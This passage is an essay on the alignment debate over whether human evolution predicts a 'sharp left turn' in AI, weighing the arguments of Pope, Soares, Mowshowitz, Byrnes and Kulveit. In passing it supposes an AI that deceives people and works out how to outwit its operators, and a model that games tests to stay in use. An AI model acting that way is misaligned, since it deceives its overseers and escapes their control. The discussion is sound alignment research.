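A commenter on Pope's essay accused him of rebutting an argument that Soares had not made. Pope's target is the idea that an inner process outpaces gradient descent, but Soares's essay never mentions gradient descent. According to the commenter, Soares's thesis concerns what happens once an AI reaches roughly human-level generality, by whatever method and at whatever speed. Such a system could reflect on itself, deceive people and have ideas that no human has had. A small and fairly gradual improvement might then be enough. For example, the system might spend a few hours reading papers on psychology and computer security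 and work out how to outwit its operators.

Pope replied that Soares was plainly discussing how developers train AI, since in the OpenMind story some of the training carries over and some fails. He added that much of his essay deals with gains that do not come from gradient descent. The commenter had mentioned Auto-GPT, a program that directs language models through longer tasks and that programmers could improve without retraining the models. Pope said this was exactly the kind of case he had in mind, and that evolution gave no reason to expect a sharp left turn from it, because there was no vast reserve for it to draw on.

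The commenter is right about the description. Soares writes of systems that begin to work well in domains that let them reshape the world "in the way that humans reshape the world and chimps don't", and he doesn't mention one learner being faster than another by some factor. The remark that AI developers have already applied the sharp left turn makes sense only on Pope's own definition, because on Soares's definition a system passes the turn only once it has become that general.

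But the objection does not show that evolution is evidence for a leap in AI. In his later comment on Mowshowitz's *Response*, Pope describes his target more broadly, as the claim that general features of optimization caused the human jump and will cause another in AI. That claim is close to Soares's argument from the attractor well. If opening a blocked channel was enough to produce the human jump, the speed of that jump is no longer a reason to believe in the well.

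Human evolution remains a partial precedent for a sharp left turn, because passing on knowledge is useful only to a creature that can produce knowledge worth passing on. Another commenter similarly argued that the human rise needed both abilities. If so, a difference between two kinds of ape that might have looked modest at the time later determined which of them would control the planet. That gives some support to Soares's idea of intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", even if brains improved smoothly.

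Pope answered that idea separately in another discussion, where he denied that AGI is a point at which some core of general intelligence becomes active inside a model and starts to plan for itself. He regards AGI as a name for a flexible learning system that developers have trained on a wide enough range of useful behavior. This claim about AI would need support even if everything he wrote about culture were true. The commenter's appeal to reflection and deception does not depend on human evolution either, so it supports Soares's conclusion but not the evidence that Pope attacked.

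## Whether AI research plays the part of evolution

Pope's argument about the missing reserve depends on which part of AI development corresponds to natural selection. If it is gradient descent, an AI's goals relate to its training as human goals relate to genetic fitness, and a jump would come from something inside the trained model. If it is AI research, gradient descent corresponds to one brain's learning over a lifetime, and a jump would come from a new way for one training run to build on another.

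### Two ways to match the levels

Byrnes illustrates the usual comparison with an AI that learns to play Pac-Man. In this comparison, gradient descent shapes the AI much as natural selection shaped the brain, which may lead people to expect gradient descent to find general intelligence the way evolution did.

Byrnes had argued against this since 2021, two years before Pope's essay, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He wrote that the comparison holds only if three things are true of future AI. An automated outer search has to find the inner algorithm. That search has to do most of the design work, so that people look at the result and cannot tell how it learns. And the inner algorithm has to be intelligent without the outer one running, just as a person can answer a hard question without first waiting for several generations of descendants. Byrnes thought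 any two of these might hold, but not all three. He preferred a different matching:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Human genome | The code that trains and runs the Pac-Man player |
| Within-lifetime learning | Training the Pac-Man player |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained Pac-Man player |

This table has no row for evolution because the engineers who write the code have taken its place. Byrnes calls their work "intelligent design". The closest thing to evolution that he expects is an automated search over a few settings, such as the number of layers, inside an algorithm that people designed and understand.

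Byrnes argued partly from the history of engineering. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not breed flying machines. People also directly invented the well-known learning algorithms, and Byrnes thinks this is no coincidence. Automated search is good at producing programs that run quickly but are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles, and a single trial can take a supercomputer weeks.

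In his 2022 post, Pope gave further reasons to compare AI training with human learning rather than evolution. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that do an AI's thinking, much as learning changes the connections in a brain. Selection can change only genes, which affect thinking by building a brain that then learns. A genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or a large network. In predicting how an AI's values will relate to its training objective, Pope gave evidence from human learning about 60% of the weight and evidence from evolution about 4%. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

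Language models don't fit neatly into Byrnes's table, because they can learn from examples within a conversation, using a procedure that gradient descent found rather than one an engineer designed. Byrnes acknowledged this in an update about GPT-3, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. If it is enough, gradient descent will have produced a general learner, and much of the usual case for comparing it to evolution will hold after all.

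### Pope's three conditions

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope lists what an AI developer would have to do to get a jump through the same mechanism as the human one:

1. Deliberately create a very obvious inner optimizer whose own objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer optimizer has.
3. Let it run without any supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimizer.

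Each condition is true of humans. The brain's learning signals do not refer to genetic fitness, and the brain updates about a billion times for each genetic update. Evolution also does not correct what people learn during their lives, even when they learn habits that will leave them childless. Pope suggests that anyone who fears having built such an inner optimizer by accident look for a part of the system that updates itself about a billion times as often as the explicit outer process.

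Mowshowitz objected to all three conditions. He asked why it matters whether anyone creates the inner optimizer deliberately, or whether it is obvious, since its effects would be the same. He thought GPT-4 might already simulate optimizers, because it has to predict the writing of people who pursue goals. He also saw no reason to care whether the inner objective mentions human values, since developers do not know how to specify those values and are unlikely to hit them exactly.

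The figure of a billion seems arbitrary to Mowshowitz, who asks why it would not be enough for the inner process to be better at whatever matters. He thinks supervision only has to be too weak to keep control, not absent. His example is human culture, which reproduction has always kept partly in check. Monastic forms of religion were bad at producing children and stayed limited in size. But culture now changes much faster relative to a human lifetime, and he sees far more people living in cultures that are bad at producing children.

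Pope replied that Mowshowitz had misread the list, which gives the conditions for a jump with the same cause as the human one, not for inner misalignment in general or for every sharp left turn. Mowshowitz admitted that he had not fully grasped this distinction when he responded, but he still did not see why the parallel needed such strict conditions. He also pointed out that evolution does nothing deliberately, so requiring a deliberate act makes the parallel looser.

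Mowshowitz is right about the word "deliberately". Nobody intended the human jump, so the word makes sense only as a prediction that developers would not stumble into such an arrangement. The rest of the list mixes two kinds of explanation. The billion-to-one ratio explains why the human jump was so large, while the missing objective and the missing supervision explain why human goals could diverge from fitness. A small advantage might therefore let an inner process escape control, as Mowshowitz fears, without producing a leap as large as the human one.

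A later reader asked whether models that reason at great length before answering now meet the conditions. Developers often train such models by rewarding correct final answers, and a model may write thousands of words on the way to one. Another reader answered that training can also respond to what the model writes along the way, whereas evolution cannot put what an animal saw into its offspring's genes. The model also starts each problem with its existing representation of human values, instead of starting from scratch like a newborn. But the same reader expected developers to abandon reasoning in human language eventually, because it is not the best medium for every problem. That would make the reasoning itself harder to correct.

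### The world as the outer loop

In the comments under the essay, Byrnes argued that the world as a whole meets Pope's three conditions, even if no single developer does. Many people and companies deliberately create inner optimizers by starting new training runs, and the objectives of these runs often omit human values. For example, a language model's basic training rewards only predicting text, and a researcher who wants to beat a benchmark may reward only the score.

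In this version, the outer optimizer is the research loop, in which researchers copy the methods that score best and funders give more money to those who use them. Byrnes estimated that this process is billions of times less powerful than the training runs. Someone probably watches the loss fall during training, but Byrnes presumed that developers often wait until a run is complete before testing the model thoroughly for safety.

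He named two points on which his argument might depend. The first was whether people unconcerned about safety will continue to have influence. He expected that they would, citing AI researcher Yann LeCun's dismissal of existential risk. The second was whether one group's training run could produce important capabilities that the best earlier run lacked. He thought it could, through a better algorithm, autonomous learning, or grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorized its training examples.

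Pope was not worried by the move from one developer to the world. He did not expect any developer to suddenly get five to nine orders of magnitude more compute than every previous developer. He also thought people would want AIs to be misaligned with the research loop's standard of success. An AI aligned with it might care about impressing its developers, doing well on benchmarks or attracting funding, which he guessed would probably be bad.

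Byrnes asked whether Pope's point about compute was a straw man. He had offered three ways a training run could be qualitatively better than any before it, and he considered a jump of five to nine orders of magnitude in compute much less plausible than any of them. Pope then narrowed his claim and edited his earlier comment to reflect this. He agreed that sudden jumps from the sources Byrnes had mentioned were more likely, and said he was denying only that the mechanism behind the human jump would recur.

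The narrower claim is easier to defend. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Even a company that tripled its spending every year would need about ten and a half years to increase it 100,000-fold and about 19 years to increase it a billion-fold. Chips also improve, so computing power grows faster than spending, but a sudden increase on this scale is still very unlikely.

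Pope made a more important change in wording when he moved from compute in his first reply to "usable optimization power" in his second. The second phrase is closer to his own account of how people began to keep what their brains were already learning. A better training algorithm could likewise let the same chips accomplish much more, so Byrnes's examples are not necessarily different in kind from the human case. They differ mainly in size, unless someone finds an algorithm that makes existing compute at least 100,000 times more effective.

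By the end of the exchange, Pope had not ruled out that one training run could leap past all the others, and had stopped trying to. Byrnes had shown that the research loop resembles evolution in some respects, but not that it holds back a comparable amount of learning.

### What a weak research loop means for goals

When people discuss evolution, they compare what selection favored with what humans want. Pope's remark about benchmarks shows that with AI research, they also have to consider what the developers intend. Suppose customers buy whichever coding model passes the most automated tests, while its developers want software that works. A model that cares only about passing tests meets the market's standard but not the developers'. A model that cares about working software departs from the market's standard in a way everyone should welcome. A third model might care about neither and pass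 the tests anyway to stay in use.

Pope is therefore right that departing from what the research loop selects is not harmful in itself. But his reply doesn't show that such departures usually lead toward what the developers want. The third model could be as successful in the market as the second.

If the research loop only selected among finished models, the case for inner misalignment would be stronger, because training would produce some set of goals and the loop would do little to correct them. Selection carries very little information. Picking the best of 1,000 models supplies at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). If several models with different goals score equally well, selecting by score does not distinguish between them.

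Developers can do much more than select the most successful systems. They choose the training data, write the reward and can pause a training run to test the model. A page of written principles with 3,000 letters contains roughly 3,000 bits, by the common estimate of about one bit per letter of English. Genes had no comparable way to specify what a person should value. They could not control a child's experiences, nor could they reward people for caring about genetic fitness, since no ancestral human had the concept.

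This direct control is a good reason to expect developers to do better than evolution, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, because a system can learn what a text says without adopting it as a goal. Soares's argument that training rewards intended and unintended goals equally when they lead to the same behavior still applies. The weakness of the outer loop makes the problem worse, since the market may never reveal a mistake that training left in place.

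Pope also traces alignment to training. In his reply to Mowshowitz, he said that programmers influence a system's alignment through its training data, training conditions and learning dynamics, and that they have no further influence once these are fixed. Mowshowitz was not reassured, because he expects developers to keep changing both the data and the methods as they build more capable systems, and each change is another chance to get them wrong.

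Byrnes did not think his preferred matching was good news either. In 2021 he said he had no idea whether it would make safe AGI easier or harder to build, and he saw very difficult inner alignment problems either way. In his 2025 review he imagined a demigod who designs human drives directly, leaves people alone for 100,000 years and returns to find behavior she never expected. She has the direct control that evolution lacked, but she doesn't supervise what she has made. Byrnes accepts that developers could watch their systems much more closely than that. His matching is therefore reassuring only to the extent that they use their control well, which cannot be inferred from evolution.

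### How companies divide their compute

Pope meant his guess about the compute spent on tuning GPT-4 to support his second condition. In Denain and Wu's figures, final runs take less than a quarter of research and development spending, which counts against it.

Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on training and research compute in 2024 rests on several assumptions. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute that year and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, a cost it spread over multiple years. Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. The reports drew on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year.

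For the final run of GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values multiply to about $130 million and the high ones to about $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere does not depend on a precise estimate for this model.

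MiniMax's share for final runs, 22.6%, is the highest of the three but quite uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated final training cost, and it may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu treat that as a lower bound because they could not also remove the research behind those models from the total.

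The pattern may well continue. *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 project on the future of advanced AI, projects that a leading company will eventually devote 35% of its compute to research experiments, 20% to generating synthetic training data, and at most about 20% to training runs. Experiments alone would use at least 1.75 times as much compute as training.

How these ratios affect Pope's argument depends on whether the experiments belong to the inner or the outer loop. Researchers run them to decide how to build the next model, which makes them part of the outer loop. If all of OpenAI's other research spending counts as outer-loop work, the outer loop received about nine times as much money as the final runs. In human evolution, the inner loop had the advantage by about a billion to one. On this reading, the figures that undercut Pope's guess also put AI development even further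 from his second condition than he supposed.

However, each experiment is also a training run, and developers usually discard the resulting model. That makes it more like the life of an animal whose learning dies with it. If OpenAI could put all of its research and development compute into its released models with no loss, the effective compute behind them would rise about tenfold. Epoch AI reported 100-fold steps between GPT generations, so this gain would equal about half a step, while a billion-fold gain would equal four and a half steps at once.

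A tenfold gain could still matter a great deal if a system were already close to a dangerous threshold. But the gain would happen only once, and tenfold is probably an overestimate, since some of the spending pays for synthetic data that already goes into the released models.

The research loop looks much weaker when measured by updates instead of money. If a training run takes a million gradient steps before researchers make their next design decision, the ratio of inner to outer updates is a million to one, however the company divides its budget. Pope used this kind of count for brains and genes, and it makes Byrnes's description of a feeble outer loop more accurate. But a high ratio alone does not create a reserve, and AI researchers keep much of the inner learning by reusing code and data and by training new models on the outputs of old ones.

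## Mowshowitz and Pope on what counts as evidence

Pope concluded from his account of human culture that forecasters have no reason to mention evolution when predicting how fast AI will advance if they understand what caused the human jump and AI development lacks that cause. He ruled out citing it as evidence, as an illustration or "for anything". Critics dispute both conditions. Kulveit, for example, doubts that anyone understands the rise of human culture well enough. Mowshowitz said he would object to Pope's rule against citing evolution even if he accepted every other argument in the essay.

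### Landmines for hubcaps

Pope illustrates the rule in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* with a story about engineers who want to build very reliable cars. Their prototypes cannot yet carry as much as one strong person, and none has caught fire. Someone warns that the cars will start to burst into flames as they get more powerful, because an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., made working cars that sometimes exploded. The engineers investigate and find that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and fitted its cars with armed landmines instead of hubcaps.

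Pope thinks other car makers can learn almost nothing from this. They can avoid the explosions by not using landmines, and there is no general "explodeyness" that spreads to everyone who builds cars. Trying to learn from EVO-Inc. could waste their effort. Engineers might conclude from its crash data that flying fragments are a major danger and put armor between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from igniting. In the human case, the landmine stands for brains learning a great deal and losing nearly all of it at death.

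The story shows only that EVO-Inc.'s explosions are no reason to think the new prototypes are unsafe, which does not establish that they are safe. It also makes Pope's case look easier than it is. In the story, a landmine obviously caused the explosions, and anyone would notice one on another car. Pope has to argue both for what caused the human jump and for the claim that this cause is absent from AI development.

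Mowshowitz answered that the landmines would be informative. If a large corporation used them as hubcaps and still dominated the market, he argued, people should reconsider whether corporations, or humans in general, notice obvious dangers. Pope replied that this assumes a cause common to the clowns and other manufacturers, which he denies. Mowshowitz has changed the story somewhat, since Pope's clowns are not human. But he has found a gap in it, because knowing that a landmine caused an explosion does not explain why the landmine was there, and the reason might apply to other companies.

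### Reference classes

A reference class is a group of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to help predict it. Mowshowitz thought Pope's rule would rule out most arguments from reference classes, because it excludes any past case whose cause is known and does not apply directly to the new one. He did not see Pope or other skeptics holding other forecasts to that standard.

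Large construction projects show why this objection has some merit. One bridge may be late because of a flood and another because of a strike. Even if planners know what caused every past delay and that none of those causes will recur, they can still sensibly expect the next bridge to be late, because the pattern of delays does not depend on any single cause.

Establishing a pattern of this kind takes many cases, however, and human evolution is usually counted as one. A reader of Pope's essay counted two: the emergence of behaviorally modern humans, who became far more capable than their relatives, and the rise of farming societies, which became far more capable than other human groups. The reader granted that Pope had plausibly explained the first jump but asked why a second followed, and suspected that the answer lay in general facts about human intelligence. Two jumps with separate causes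 would be the beginnings of a pattern, but if both came from accumulating culture, they share a cause and Pope's explanation covers them both.

One of Pope's defenders denied that Pope's standard was unusual, since the cases in a reference class are closely analogous to one another. For instance, natural selection does not by default favor traits that help a group at the expense of its members, for reasons biologists understand. Nobody would conclude from this that elections cannot select political parties, because voters choose among groups directly. The defender is right that a known mechanism can make an analogy fail, but the bridges show that it does not always do so.

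### The world that would have reassured us

Mowshowitz then imagined a world in which civilization had taken millions of years to reach its present level through slow, steady gains, and people consciously tried above all to spread their genes. He thought it would be crazy for forecasters in that world to have the same expectations about AI as forecasters in this one, so the actual history must count as evidence.

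Bayes's rule makes it possible to say how much. Let *G* be the hypothesis that general features of optimization cause sharp left turns, in AI as well as in evolution, and let *J* be the human jump. The rule gives the probability of *G* after learning that *J* happened:

P(*G* | *J*) = P(*J* | *G*) P(*G*) / [P(*J* | *G*) P(*G*) + P(*J* | not *G*) P(not *G*)]

As Pope described the dispute, Soares believes that the human jump was almost certain if such general causes exist and almost impossible if they do not. Pope believes that it was almost certain even without them, because culture would have produced it.

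The following numbers are invented. The starting probability that general causes exist is 0.3, and the probability of the jump if they exist is 1.

| Chance of the jump without general causes | Overall chance of the jump | Probability of general causes after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The top row is the view that Pope attributes to Soares, and the bottom row is Pope's own. In the row for 0.5, the calculation is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.46. Every row uses the same probability for the jump if general causes exist. The rows differ only in how likely the jump was without them, and that difference is enough to leave one forecaster's estimate unchanged and make another certain.

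In the table's first three rows, a history without a jump, as in Mowshowitz's imaginary world, would have reduced the probability of general causes from 0.3 to zero. A forecaster's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to the present one, so Mowshowitz is right that the jump must raise the probability at least slightly. But in the row for 0.9 it rises only from 0.30 to 0.32, because a history without a jump, though it would have been very reassuring, was never likely.

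One reader who sided with Pope said that Mowshowitz's imaginary world would have made the optimists' case much stronger, but that the actual world gives pessimists no support. This can be strictly true only if the imaginary world had no chance of occurring, though it is nearly true if that chance was small.

Pope answered that the imaginary world is close to impossible. He said it would break almost all his models of how optimizing processes gain capabilities, and his new forecast would depend on whatever models replaced them. This is consistent with the bottom row, where the jump was bound to happen. Mowshowitz said he could easily write a novel about a culture that honored people for maximizing their genetic fitness and developed slowly as a result. Another commenter objected that being able to write the novel does not make its world plausible, because an author can ignore the holes in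 it.

Mowshowitz offered a milder alternative, in which the human jump came later, more gradually and by a different route, and people were less inclined to change their behavior in unfamiliar situations. This version is harder to dismiss because Pope's mechanism implies that knowledge will outpace genetic change once it accumulates, but not when that starts, how steep the rise is or how people behave afterward. The original example also combines slow progress with people who want to spread their genes, so it mixes evidence about capabilities with evidence about goals. Each kind of evidence needs its own likelihoods, and those for goals depend on a separate dispute over whether modern humans are newly trained systems.

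### Where the cause came from

A sufficient explanation for the human jump does not by itself justify the bottom row. It shows that the jump was nearly certain once a species had begun to accumulate culture, but not how likely a species was to begin, or whether general causes made that more likely.

If a species was equally likely to acquire culture with or without general causes, learning that one did so leaves the probability at 0.3, and the jump that followed doesn't change it. If general causes made acquiring culture twice as likely, the probability rises from the same invented starting point to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46, even though culture fully explains the jump. This calculation is a formal version of asking why the landmine was there.

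Pope's inference therefore needs the further premise that AI development does not share whatever gave humans culture. Soares could answer that people had to become good enough at thinking before they had anything worth passing on, and that this is the general cause he had in mind. Pope could answer that brains improved smoothly throughout. Bayes's rule can help identify what they would have to show, but neither answer follows from it.

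### Shared causes in different places

Evolution and AI development share some causes, such as the laws of physics. Pope did not deny this, but argued that a shared cause can have different effects in each because the causal structures around it differ.

His main example is that a more powerful optimizer, running for longer, makes more progress. In AI development, this implies that more computing power will continue to improve models roughly as it has before. In human evolution, the same cause produced an extremely sharp rise because it operated alongside cultural transmission, which suddenly made far more learning usable. Human history does show that optimization power speeds up progress, but this gives no new reason to expect a jump in AI.

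Under a later post by Soares, several commenters debated a similar point mathematically. One argued that mutation and selection are equivalent to gradient descent when the steps are very small. If mutants differ slightly and randomly from their parent, the fitter ones leave more descendants, so on average the population moves in the direction of increasing fitness. Another replied that the two processes differ in their randomness and step sizes. Even an exact equivalence would not settle the matter for Pope, because selection acts on minds only through genes.

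Pope applied the same reasoning to people who switch from comparing evolution with gradient descent to comparing it with programmers. The reasons programmers choose a training method have little in common with whatever caused evolution to arrive at one, so he thinks the new comparison fails too. He also denied that he was demanding anything unusual, because most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other, just as the pattern of dust on his pillow is not evidence about North Korea's nuclear weapons program.

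Mowshowitz agreed about the dust but disagreed that evolution and AI are so unrelated. He thought differences in causal structure usually weaken an inference without invalidating it, and that almost any useful comparison is between things that differ somewhat in this way.

Mowshowitz also suspected a double standard. He said Pope often cites parallels between humans and AIs as grounds for optimism, although it would be easy to list just as many differences between them. Pope replied that brains and AI systems share components that play similar roles. For example, brains learn without gradient descent, so some other learning rule must be competitive, at least for brain-like designs. Brains also need far less data than GPT-4 did, so some design must learn much more from each example.

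These are good inferences, but they show only that something is possible. Evolution supports some inferences of the same kind, including one that Pope accepts, that human-level general intelligence can exist. His example about data is also not entirely reassuring, because a developer who suddenly discovered such a design might make very rapid progress.

### What each of them conceded

Mowshowitz accepted that he had read Pope's conclusion as stronger than Pope meant it, though he was still puzzled about how else to read the original wording. Pope explained that he had been rejecting both the use of the human turn as evidence for an AI turn and the attempts to rescue evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI development. Mowshowitz also apologized for generalizing one of Pope's specific claims about alignment techniques.

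His most important concession was that if the human outcome was sufficiently overdetermined, meaning that it would have come about in almost any case, there is no reason to cite it as evidence. People should then discuss the mechanisms that made it inevitable. He thought the outcome was somewhat overdetermined, but not enough to make human history irrelevant. He added that those mechanisms are not obvious to most people until they look at what happened, and that an argument that skipped the example would seem to make a giant leap.

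He also suggested that Pope might already have absorbed the same evidence from other sources, and so could not see why people kept bringing it up. This would explain part of the disagreement, since people learn little from the contraception example if they already know that a system can learn goals other than the one its training selected for, but may learn a lot if they have never considered the possibility.

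Pope allowed that some causes are shared and that human history supports a few conclusions about AI, though he considered these trivial or obvious. They included that general intelligence is possible and that a fresh copy of a system will behave differently if it learns from different data. He also rated human culture as moderately similar to AIs that seek out their own training data. He did not concede that any of this was evidence for a sharp left turn.

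Mowshowitz and Pope both said that forecasters should stop arguing over how similar evolution and AI are and build causal models of each. In Pope's procedure, a forecaster uses human history to revise a model of human evolution, applies those revisions to any causes that also appear in a model of AI development, and then checks whether the predicted risk has changed. Mowshowitz agreed, and thought most of their real disagreement was about what those models would contain.

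### Proof or aid to thought

Soares returned to the analogy on October 25, 2023, less than three weeks after Mowshowitz's reply. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, posted under his forum name (So8res, 2023), he predicted that minds produced by training would care about strange correlates of what the training rewarded. He compared them to people, who have no preference for whatever food would best spread their genes but do prefer their ice cream frozen.

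One commenter complained that evolution does not grow minds, only the settings for minds that then learn, and asked why anyone still used such a disputed example. A second commenter replied by separating two arguments. The first is that humans are misaligned with evolution, so AIs will be misaligned with their training objectives. The second commenter agreed that this argument is weak. The other argument is that thinking about evolution helps people notice features of AI training that could produce unwanted goals, and they can then examine AI directly without referring to evolution. The second commenter guessed that Soares and most others meant this latter argument.

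A comment in *natural selection vs gradient descent*, a discussion from earlier that year, treats evolution in much the same way. The commenter wrote that training a system with a certain reward does not guarantee that it will adopt that reward as its goal, or even know what the reward is. They considered evolution a perfectly good example of this, but said that anyone who dislikes it can use another.

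A single counterexample, such as the human case, is enough to refute the claim that selecting for something always produces a mind that wants it, but it cannot show how often selection fails to do so. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimist named Doomimir explains at length that systems do not automatically pursue what their training rewards. His opponent, Simplicia, agrees and calls the contrary belief "a really dumb idea". She thinks developers can predict which training methods will produce which goals, and the counterexample does not refute that view.

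Another commenter insisted that evolution and AI training must share enough causal structure for any lesson to carry over, because even an aid to thought can mislead by drawing attention to the wrong features. The critic who had complained about Soares's example asked whether the analogy predicts anything besides disaster. A defender listed several parallels. For instance, a species adapted to a narrow niche resembles a network that has fitted its training examples too closely, and species lose unused organs much as networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. The critic replied that people had fitted these parallels after the fact, whereas the study of brains had inspired network designs. That is a reason to prefer brains as a source of ideas, but a comparison can help someone notice a danger even if it has never helped engineers design a network.

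Yudkowsky's complaint about critics who dismiss the human case makes sense only if that case is evidence, so he uses evolution as more than an aid. In June 2025, *Foom & Doom 2* still listed the evolution analogy as one of three apparent points of disagreement with Yudkowsky, along with how much an AI's preferences concern future outcomes and how narrow a target alignment has to hit.

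## Kulveit's doubt that the rise of human culture is understood

Kulveit disputes the first condition of Pope's rule against citing evolution, which is that people understand what caused the jump in human capabilities. He agrees that culture was important, but he considers it somewhere between speculative and wrong to say that the jump happened because humans found a way to preserve knowledge that every other species loses when individuals die.

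### Other routes past death

Kulveit first objected in the comments under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, and expanded the point in his own post after the prize. Animals inherit more than their genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and some parents teach. Mothers influence their young through hormones and pass on symbionts, organisms that live in or on another's body. In epigenetic inheritance, chemical marks on DNA can change how active a gene is in the next generation. A young beaver may grow up behind a dam its ancestors built.

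Kulveit infers that passing on some of what an organism gains in its lifetime is so useful that evolution has found ways to do it many times. It would therefore be surprising if evolution had left vast benefits of this kind unused. If a way to pass information between generations were enough to obtain them, other species that learn a lot from their parents should have built civilizations too.

One commenter answered that most of these channels are far weaker than speech. Epigenetic marks only adjust how much protein a gene produces, and a dam does not pass on the skill of building one. Pope replied that the animal channels are roughly saturated, so each generation gains only a fixed advantage, like the lion cub in his example. Kulveit disagreed, because he thought animals could transmit more than they do, but that the drawbacks of the extra learning would outweigh its benefits.

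An increase in the capacity to pass on knowledge could have started the human rise if the existing capacity was already fully used. Otherwise, something else must have made more knowledge worth passing on.

Another commenter suggested why a valuable reserve might remain unused. A brain that is good at absorbing accumulated knowledge is useful only once such knowledge exists, and knowledge accumulates only among creatures with such brains. Natural selection does not favor a trait because it would help distant descendants, so a species could go without either for a very long time. This explanation answers Kulveit's objection to Pope's reserve, but it also implies that humans crossed a threshold, and it does not explain how.

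### Mirror neurons

Kulveit's main technical example is the mirror neuron, a brain cell that fires both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual do the same. He cites an estimate that about 10% of the neurons in two areas of monkey cortex are mirror neurons, and takes this as a sign that monkeys have a high-capacity channel for imitation.

Researchers first recorded mirror neurons in macaques in the early 1990s. But macaques rarely copy unfamiliar actions, so having many mirror neurons evidently does not make a species good at imitation. In humans, though, studies of brain stimulation and brain damage suggest that the corresponding areas help people copy body movements. Many researchers also think that mirror neurons acquire their matching responses largely through experience, for example when an animal watches its own hand grasp something. If so, they are partly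 a product of learning rather than an adaptation for imitation.

Kulveit's broader point does not depend on these cells. He invites readers to estimate how much a young animal could learn by watching. If it watched others for two hours a day for three years and took in one useful bit a second, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would receive about 7.9 million bits, or roughly a megabyte. So watching is not obviously a narrow channel. But nobody knows how much of this an animal can understand and use, and most of it would repeat what its grandparents had already seen.

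### Culture as a second search

Kulveit suggests instead that human ancestors could already pass on learning, and did so as far as it was worthwhile, before some other change made learning more valuable. His leading candidate for that change is that culture became a second evolutionary search. Ideas and habits vary, people copy some more than others, and the successful ones give rise to new variants. This search runs in many brains at once, continues when any one person dies, and moves faster than genetic evolution. Kulveit credits it with finding fire, symbolic communication, and groups that specialize and trade.

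He thinks the search began when ideas started to spread faster than they died out. Epidemiologists describe the same threshold with the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new cases each case causes. If each person who holds an idea passes it to 0.9 others, then after 50 rounds of copying the expected number of new holders is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. If each passes it to 1.1 others, the number is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A small change in how people live or communicate can therefore determine whether an idea dies out or spreads widely.

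One reader thought the important change was that copying became easy. Lions pass on hunting techniques because they have to hunt anyway and their cubs can watch. People can pass on almost anything by talking, so even a slightly useful idea is worth sharing.

However, the spread of single ideas cannot be the whole difference between human and animal culture. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) reports that humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time. A song that spreads must gain singers faster than it loses them, at least for a while, but whale culture has not grown the way human culture has. Kulveit's account needs the stronger condition that ideas keep producing further useful ideas.

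He also lists competing explanations without choosing among them. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis holds that individuals who could outwit their rivals left more offspring, so each generation faced cleverer rivals and brains kept growing. The social brain hypothesis attributes this growth to the demands of life in large groups. The self-domestication hypothesis holds that humans selected one another for low aggression, as breeders select tame animals, and so became able to cooperate on a larger scale. Kulveit allows that several of these may be true at once, or that the real cause was stranger.

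### The 128-bit spell

To show why the cause matters, Kulveit imagines a world in which anyone who exactly repeats a certain 128-bit string, the equivalent of 16 characters of ordinary computer text, can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50%. A species that can pass on a million bits but lacks the right 128 gets no benefit, and doubling its capacity to two million would not help. Once someone finds the string, the full advantage comes at once.

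It would also spread quickly. If every child of a carrier learns the string perfectly, the ratio of carriers to everyone else grows by half each generation. Starting from one carrier in 10,000 people, carriers become the majority after 23 generations, or about 460 years using Pope's figure of 20 years per generation.

Copying errors add a second threshold. Let *e* be the chance of getting any one bit wrong. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − *e*)¹²⁸, so on average each carrier leaves

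1.5 × (1 − *e*)¹²⁸

carriers in the next generation, as long as carriers are rare. With an error rate of 1%, this comes to 0.41 and the spell dies out. With an error rate of 0.1%, it comes to 1.32 and the spell spreads. The dividing line is an error rate of about 0.32%. Brains that became steadily more accurate would show no benefit until they crossed it, so smooth improvement in brains, which Pope assumes, is compatible with a sudden discovery.

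Taken literally, the example is virtually impossible, because people would not find the spell by guessing. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings of 128 bits, and 10,000 people trying one a second for a million years would test fewer than a billionth of a billionth of them. Unlike the spell, real discoveries usually have useful partial versions. A person who can keep a fire going but not light one already benefits from fire, and such steps make the rise more gradual. Kulveit uses the spell only to show that a jump need not come from a wider channel. He thinks nobody knows whether human history was more like the spell or more like Pope's reserve.

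### Wolves and chihuahuas

A supporter of Pope had pointed out that children imitate better than chimpanzees. Kulveit considers this weak evidence of what started the human rise. He estimates that human genes have evolved for about ten thousand generations in conditions that culture shaped, so children may imitate well because their ancestors already depended on culture.

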